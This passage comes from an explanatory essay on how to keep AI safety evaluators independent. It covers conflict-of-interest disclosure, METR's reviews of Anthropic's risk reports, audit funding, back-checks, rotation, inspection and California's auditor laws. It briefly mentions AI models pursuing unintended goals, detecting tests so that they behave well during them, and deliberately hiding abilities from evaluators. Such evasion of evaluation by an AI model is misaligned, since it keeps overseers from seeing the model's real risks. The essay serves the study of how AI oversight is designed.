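Two of the conditions directly concern independence. Section 2.2 requires that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes specific questions, such as whether any staff on the evaluation also currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose equity stakes held by a competitor.

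Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about the AI industry's influence, thinks the specific questions miss too much. Bak-Coleman's first objection, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is that the employment question covers only current jobs. A person who left the developer last month, or who has an unsigned job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

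Bak-Coleman gives three examples of evaluators with ties to the companies they evaluated. One researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report on one of OpenAI's models. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

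The answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report as the source for the job talks. So METR apparently disclosed more than the question covered, and the broad wording of section 2.4 arguably required it to. But a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the talks, and a less careful evaluator could have left them out of its report. The Forum could fix this by adding a question about recent jobs, consulting and current offers.

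The second objection, raised by Bak-Coleman, is that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to continue. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake did influence the work, it would more likely make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI than too kind. US heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

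Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the donors and charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a safety group with similar ties to oil companies.

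Finding independent funding may be the hardest problem to solve, because an evaluator that refuses developers' fees needs other donors, and the most willing often made their fortunes in technology. A donor who owns AI shares may prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears AI may prefer an alarming one. Under its own policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. This test closely resembles the accountants' idea of independence in appearance, but readers can apply it only if they know who the donors are and what they own.

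People involved in the Forum responded to the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which prompted the second post on 3 December.

### What METR added to the test results

METR's 2026 reviews show why readers might want an evaluator's judgment despite these ties. In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, in which AI models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of safeguards or training.

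If good safeguards had kept the risk low, they might also work on a more capable successor, but if the model's limited ability had kept it low, the conclusion might no longer hold once Anthropic trained a better model. A harness can measure what a model does on a set of tasks, but those measurements don't show which of these reasons explains the absence of a disaster.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the public version left out made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

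The next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relied even more on evidence that readers couldn't see. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which no standard benchmark measures. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

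METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories for the embedded team, so the two pieces of work may have had different terms.

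METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether important findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. NPR reports that the assessment still raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation.

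METR had used a different procedure earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

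In November, an outsider who doubted METR's conclusion could not rerun the analysis, because the evidence was inside Anthropic. Readers could see from the table of redactions how much they were taking on trust. To decide whether METR deserved it, they also needed to know that one of its evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic.

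## Which arrangements protect the auditor's judgment?

An audit fails if the auditor misses a problem, if somebody suppresses what the auditor found, or if the auditee games the test. Rechecking auditors' work has the best evidence and helps with the first two failures. Most other remedies make sense in principle but have less evidence. Rotating auditors can make audits worse at first.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

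An auditor has less reason to suppress a finding if the client can't hire or dismiss the auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund based on this idea. Leading AI companies would pay into the fund, an independent non-profit would run it, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million.

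Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of one AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits. But a levy on capital spending might raise little from a developer that rents its computers.

The best evidence for central payment is the Gujarat experiment, which tested it only in combination with other changes. The proposed fund would start as a voluntary scheme, with its first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that disliked the fund's assessors could therefore stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but assessors would still need companies to give them access to their systems.

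Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. If only two groups can assess whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a random draw between them adds little independence. The fund could still choose the auditor and let the company object only to a specific conflict of interest.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want the audits to be accurate. But an insurer that caps its cover at $100 million has no financial reason to investigate whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

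### Back-checks

Back-checks, which were part of the Gujarat package, can expose both carelessness and leniency. In AI, a second evaluator can reread transcripts the harness has saved, which costs much less than measuring a chimney again.

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 transcripts and wrongly clears 50 of them. A random 10 percent sample is almost certain to include at least one of the 50. If the auditor wrongly clears only three, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 27 percent. A small sample will therefore expose an auditor who is often lenient, but it will probably miss a rare mistake, however serious.

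The second auditor could improve those odds by also reading every transcript on which the first auditor overruled the harness. The biggest warning sign in credit ratings issued before 2008 was how far the agency had departed from its own model. Under a similar rule, a second analyst would have reviewed every rating that departed from the model.

Back-checking 10 percent of an audit costs more than 10 percent of the audit's price, because the second team also has to learn how the system works. The company must also give another group of outsiders access to its secrets.

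### Publishing the plan and the logs

If an evaluator publishes its logs, anyone can score the same replies again without paying to rerun the model. Suppose the evaluator counts 40 harmful replies out of 1,000. A critic who thinks incomplete bomb-making instructions should also count might find 70. Readers can then see that the two disagree about what counts as harmful, and decide which definition they prefer.

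Publishing hiring-software audits helped in New York, where the State Comptroller's staff found potential problems that the city's own department had missed. But a log contains only the tests that somebody ran and chose to release. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend pre-registration, in which the evaluator records its questions, measures and criteria for success before it sees any results. If an evaluator registers ten runs and publishes nine, readers know to ask about the tenth. Pre-registration also makes it harder for a developer to test ten variants and report only the luckiest.

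The main drawback of publishing a log is that it reveals the held-out questions. An evaluator can instead publish a checksum of the log straight away, give the full log to a second evaluator in confidence, and make it public when the test is no longer in use. The checksum lets readers confirm later that nobody has altered the file.

### Bans on selling advice

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars consulting for Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those firms.

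A ban on advice reduces what an auditor can lose by reporting a problem. If a client pays $1 million for the audit and $3 million for advice, a critical report puts $4 million at risk, compared with $1 million under the ban. The ban also prevents an auditor from reviewing its own work, for example by helping a company design a safety monitor and then certifying it. The EU limits advisory services too, and Chartered Accountants Ireland, a professional body, credits those limits with strengthening auditors' independence.

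An auditor banned from advising its audit clients can still lose the audit fee, and a client that wants advice has to explain its systems to a second firm. Few people in AI have the right skills, so the best adviser and the best auditor may be the same organisation.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors not to depend too heavily on one client for income. Other professions often limit one client's share to 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. There are few leading AI companies, and an evaluator with five equal clients gets 20 percent from each, so the paper suggests AI may need a higher limit.

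### Does rotation help?

Changing the auditor every few years keeps it from growing too close to the client, and a new auditor may notice something the previous one had stopped looking for. The United States requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years, while the EU requires the whole audit firm to change periodically. The PCAOB also considered requiring firms to rotate but dropped the idea after legislators pushed back, according to Tysiac's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*.

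Researchers disagree about which kind of rotation works, changing the audit firm or changing the audit partner. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* studied a system that required both. It found that changing the partner appeared to improve audit quality, as measured by clients' reported earnings, and that any benefit of the system probably came from this change. *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) found that a new firm brought a fresh look at the key areas of an audit, while a new partner may have had limited influence. The studies measured different things, so both could be right. The first study also allows that changing the partner might help only when firms rotate too.

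Rotation has a clearer drawback. After the Netherlands made firm rotation compulsory, errors became more likely in first-year audits, and audit firms' discounts to win prestigious clients may have made this worse. Chartered Accountants Ireland also mentions higher costs for companies and a limited choice of new auditors.

Suppose an auditor finds 55 percent of problems in its first year with a client and 70 percent in each later year. If the client changes auditors every three years, average detection is 65 percent. If a long-serving auditor reports 80 percent of the problems it finds, rotation increases the share of all problems reported only if the rotating auditors report more than 86 percent of what they find.

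An AI company's systems change quickly and take months to understand, so rotating evaluators frequently could be expensive. Replacing the lead evaluator while keeping some of the team would preserve more knowledge, but the evaluators' organisation would still want the company to invite it back.

Cooling-off periods address a narrower conflict, in which an auditor is judging a recent or future employer. They also reduce the expertise available for audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a specific technical job on the audit without leading it.

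### Accreditation and liability

Accreditation checks an auditor's skills and procedures in advance, so it mainly reduces the number of problems that auditors miss. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for AI auditors, with extra certificates in fields such as biosecurity. They also propose revoking accreditation as a penalty for bad work.

Approved status is weak protection if nobody tests the auditor's performance. The approved payment-card scanners in the 2019 study all certified a shop with serious flaws. An accreditor could give each applicant a model with planted faults and count how many the applicant finds. Keeping this test up to date would take effort, and a heavy application process could exclude a three-person team that is better at finding faults than a large firm.

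Liability makes an auditor pay for negligence, which gives it a reason to look harder and to report what it finds. The right amount is hard to set. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 and faces a 1 percent chance of a $200 million claim. The expected cost is $2 million, four times the fee, so a well-funded firm would refuse the job. An evaluator with only $3 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $30,000, although the threat of closure may still deter it from taking the job.

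Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. They favour a limited safe harbour, meaning legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. Limited protection seems sensible, since an auditor who did careful work shouldn't face ruin because an AI company disliked the result.

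### Who inspects the auditors?

The PCAOB rechecks a sample of each audit firm's finished work. It inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, then publishes a report on each.

Inspection seems to improve audits. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that clients might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, so the inspections are a plausible cause.

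The benefits of inspection may extend to clients that inspectors cannot examine. Shroff found that inspecting non-US auditors improved the financial reporting of all their clients, including companies not subject to the US rules.

Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of companies' internal controls, auditors gave more adverse opinions on those controls. They also gave more of these opinions to clients whose accounts were wrong, so they were not just being harsher with everybody. Audit fees rose, presumably to cover the extra work.

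Public inspection is expensive. Canadian Accountant reports that public companies and broker-dealers pay $306 million a year to support the PCAOB, even after an 18.4 percent reduction. Over the past year, the board's budget fell by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent.

The cuts make the latest inspection results hard to interpret. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had signed without enough evidence, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Those accounts may still have been correct.

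| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its improved inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation. It estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone caused the four largest firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025, so either the audits or the inspections must have changed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and audit firms can privately challenge draft findings before publication.

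The post presents the idea of a weaker inspector as speculation. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which favouritism towards the four largest firms would not explain, though general leniency might. The PCAOB could test this by asking experienced inspectors to regrade a mix of 2024 and 2025 audits without telling them the year or the original result.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar inspector for AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the inspector could withdraw accreditation or hire a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. They also use four AI Assurance Levels to specify how deep an audit should be and how independent the auditor should be. They roughly estimate the cost of each level, per audit for the first two and per year for the others.

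| Level | Access and time | Main independence conditions | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system and a little internal information, for weeks or a few months | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some access to model internals, safety documents and staff interviews, for months | Cooling-off periods, varied income, published terms | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
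| 3, high | Any system, record or decision, over several years | Money from a source other than the auditee; an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Several million dollars | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced visits | Several independently selected teams | Several million dollars | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

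At level one, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level two, the auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The paper recommends level one as the minimum for all leading AI developers and level two soon for the most advanced.

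The levels make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a full audit, but they use one number for both depth and independence. Readers would learn more from two separate ratings, because an evaluator with level-three access to a company could still take its money, and a charity with complete financial independence could have access only to the public version of the model.

The paper's conditions apply in some form at every level. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, other team members should disclose any they hold, and payment must not depend on the result. Several of the paper's listed contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or other groups that would gain work if governments required such audits.

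### What the law requires

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI company to have an audit.

SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for approving "independent verification organizations". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets these organisations charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues a company over harm caused by its AI, the court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, and possibly to look for a lenient auditor.

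AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely scientific study of a model's behaviour might fall outside the definition.

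Registered auditors may not audit systems they materially designed or operated. They may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the auditee during a covered audit, which would rule out the kind of talks a METR evaluator was having with Anthropic. But an evaluator could start negotiating as soon as the audit ends, because legislators dropped an earlier 12-month ban on joining the auditee afterwards.

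The register is weaker than accreditation. Auditors must describe their methods, and the state can remove them for breaking the rules, but they don't have to pass a test of skill, and California says registration is not an endorsement. The state agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

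Other US proposals go further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would require annual independent audits of large AI developers. By July 2026, the legislature had passed it and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. A draft federal bill would require a licensed organisation to verify large developers' compliance twice a year. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement to state ones, but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

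The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must also have independent evaluations, including after release, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is practical, but it makes the requirement weakest when evaluators are scarce, which is also when each one is hardest to replace.

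### Professional auditors or AI specialists?

The White House accord's pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators doesn't define who qualifies. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assurance, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that without these requirements, two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour.

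California business groups made a similar argument when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They wanted auditors to hold professional certification, owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct. Their members include companies that might have to pay for audits, and those companies gain if strict qualifications delay an audit requirement. Under the final law, licensed accountants who follow their professional standards automatically satisfy the independence and reporting rules.

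Technical evaluators put more weight on knowing how models fail and having deep enough access to see those failures. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. An accountant may be excellent at checking whether a company followed its release procedure but unable to tell whether a model is deliberately hiding an ability. Specialist evaluators also have a stake in this argument, because it brings work, donations and access to groups like theirs.

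Each group's history supports the other's complaint. Accountants have signed SOC 2 reports after relying too heavily on software, and the AI evaluators' disclosure checklist left out recent jobs and ongoing talks about new ones. Desai accepts that AI audits need both kinds of expertise, and the paper on assurance levels suggests mixed teams under one lead auditor.

Deciding who should lead the audit is harder. If an accounting firm leads and has agreed a narrow scope with the client, the AI specialist may be unable to investigate an unexpected result. If a specialist group leads, it might have no system for checking its own work. A contract could let the specialists extend the technical tests and have a separate reviewer check for conflicts of interest and review the evidence before anyone signs.

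### One design and its leaks

Suppose a common fund assigns an evaluator to an AI company. The evaluator uses an open harness with 2,000 held-out questions, and the company gets one official run. A second evaluator then rereads a random 10 percent of the transcripts.

Under this design, the company can't train on the answers, pick the best of several runs or shop for a lenient evaluator. Outsiders can also check the scorer in advance.

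Suppose the company's systems have 20 serious problems. The evaluator can't examine six of them, because they concern models or monitoring systems outside the agreed scope. The evaluator's questions reveal nine of the other 14, but the evaluator wrongly dismisses three of those nine. Each of the three appears in ten transcripts. A 10 percent sample of transcripts has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, so the second evaluator recovers about two of the three problems. The company then redacts two findings as trade secrets.

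| Stage | Problems lost | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 |
| Outside the agreed scope | 6 | 14 |
| No question brings it out | 5 | 9 |
| Evaluator dismisses it and the back-check misses it | 1 | 8 |
| Company redacts it | 2 | 6 |

The public learns about six of the 20 problems. Eleven of the other 14 are lost before the evaluator reads any transcripts. A larger back-check would recover at most one more problem.

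The real losses could be higher. If the harness cuts off long answers, both evaluators will miss the rest. A model that detects the test may behave well in all 2,000 cases. The company might also change the model a month later, and the report would describe a system that customers no longer use.

Some of these losses have partial remedies. The second evaluator can use a different harness for some of the questions, and the report can expire when the company makes a major change. The fund could reduce the biggest loss in the table by setting the scope as well as choosing the evaluator, and by publishing a list of everything the company refused to let the evaluator examine. Readers would then know where access was denied, although the list would not reveal the six hidden problems.
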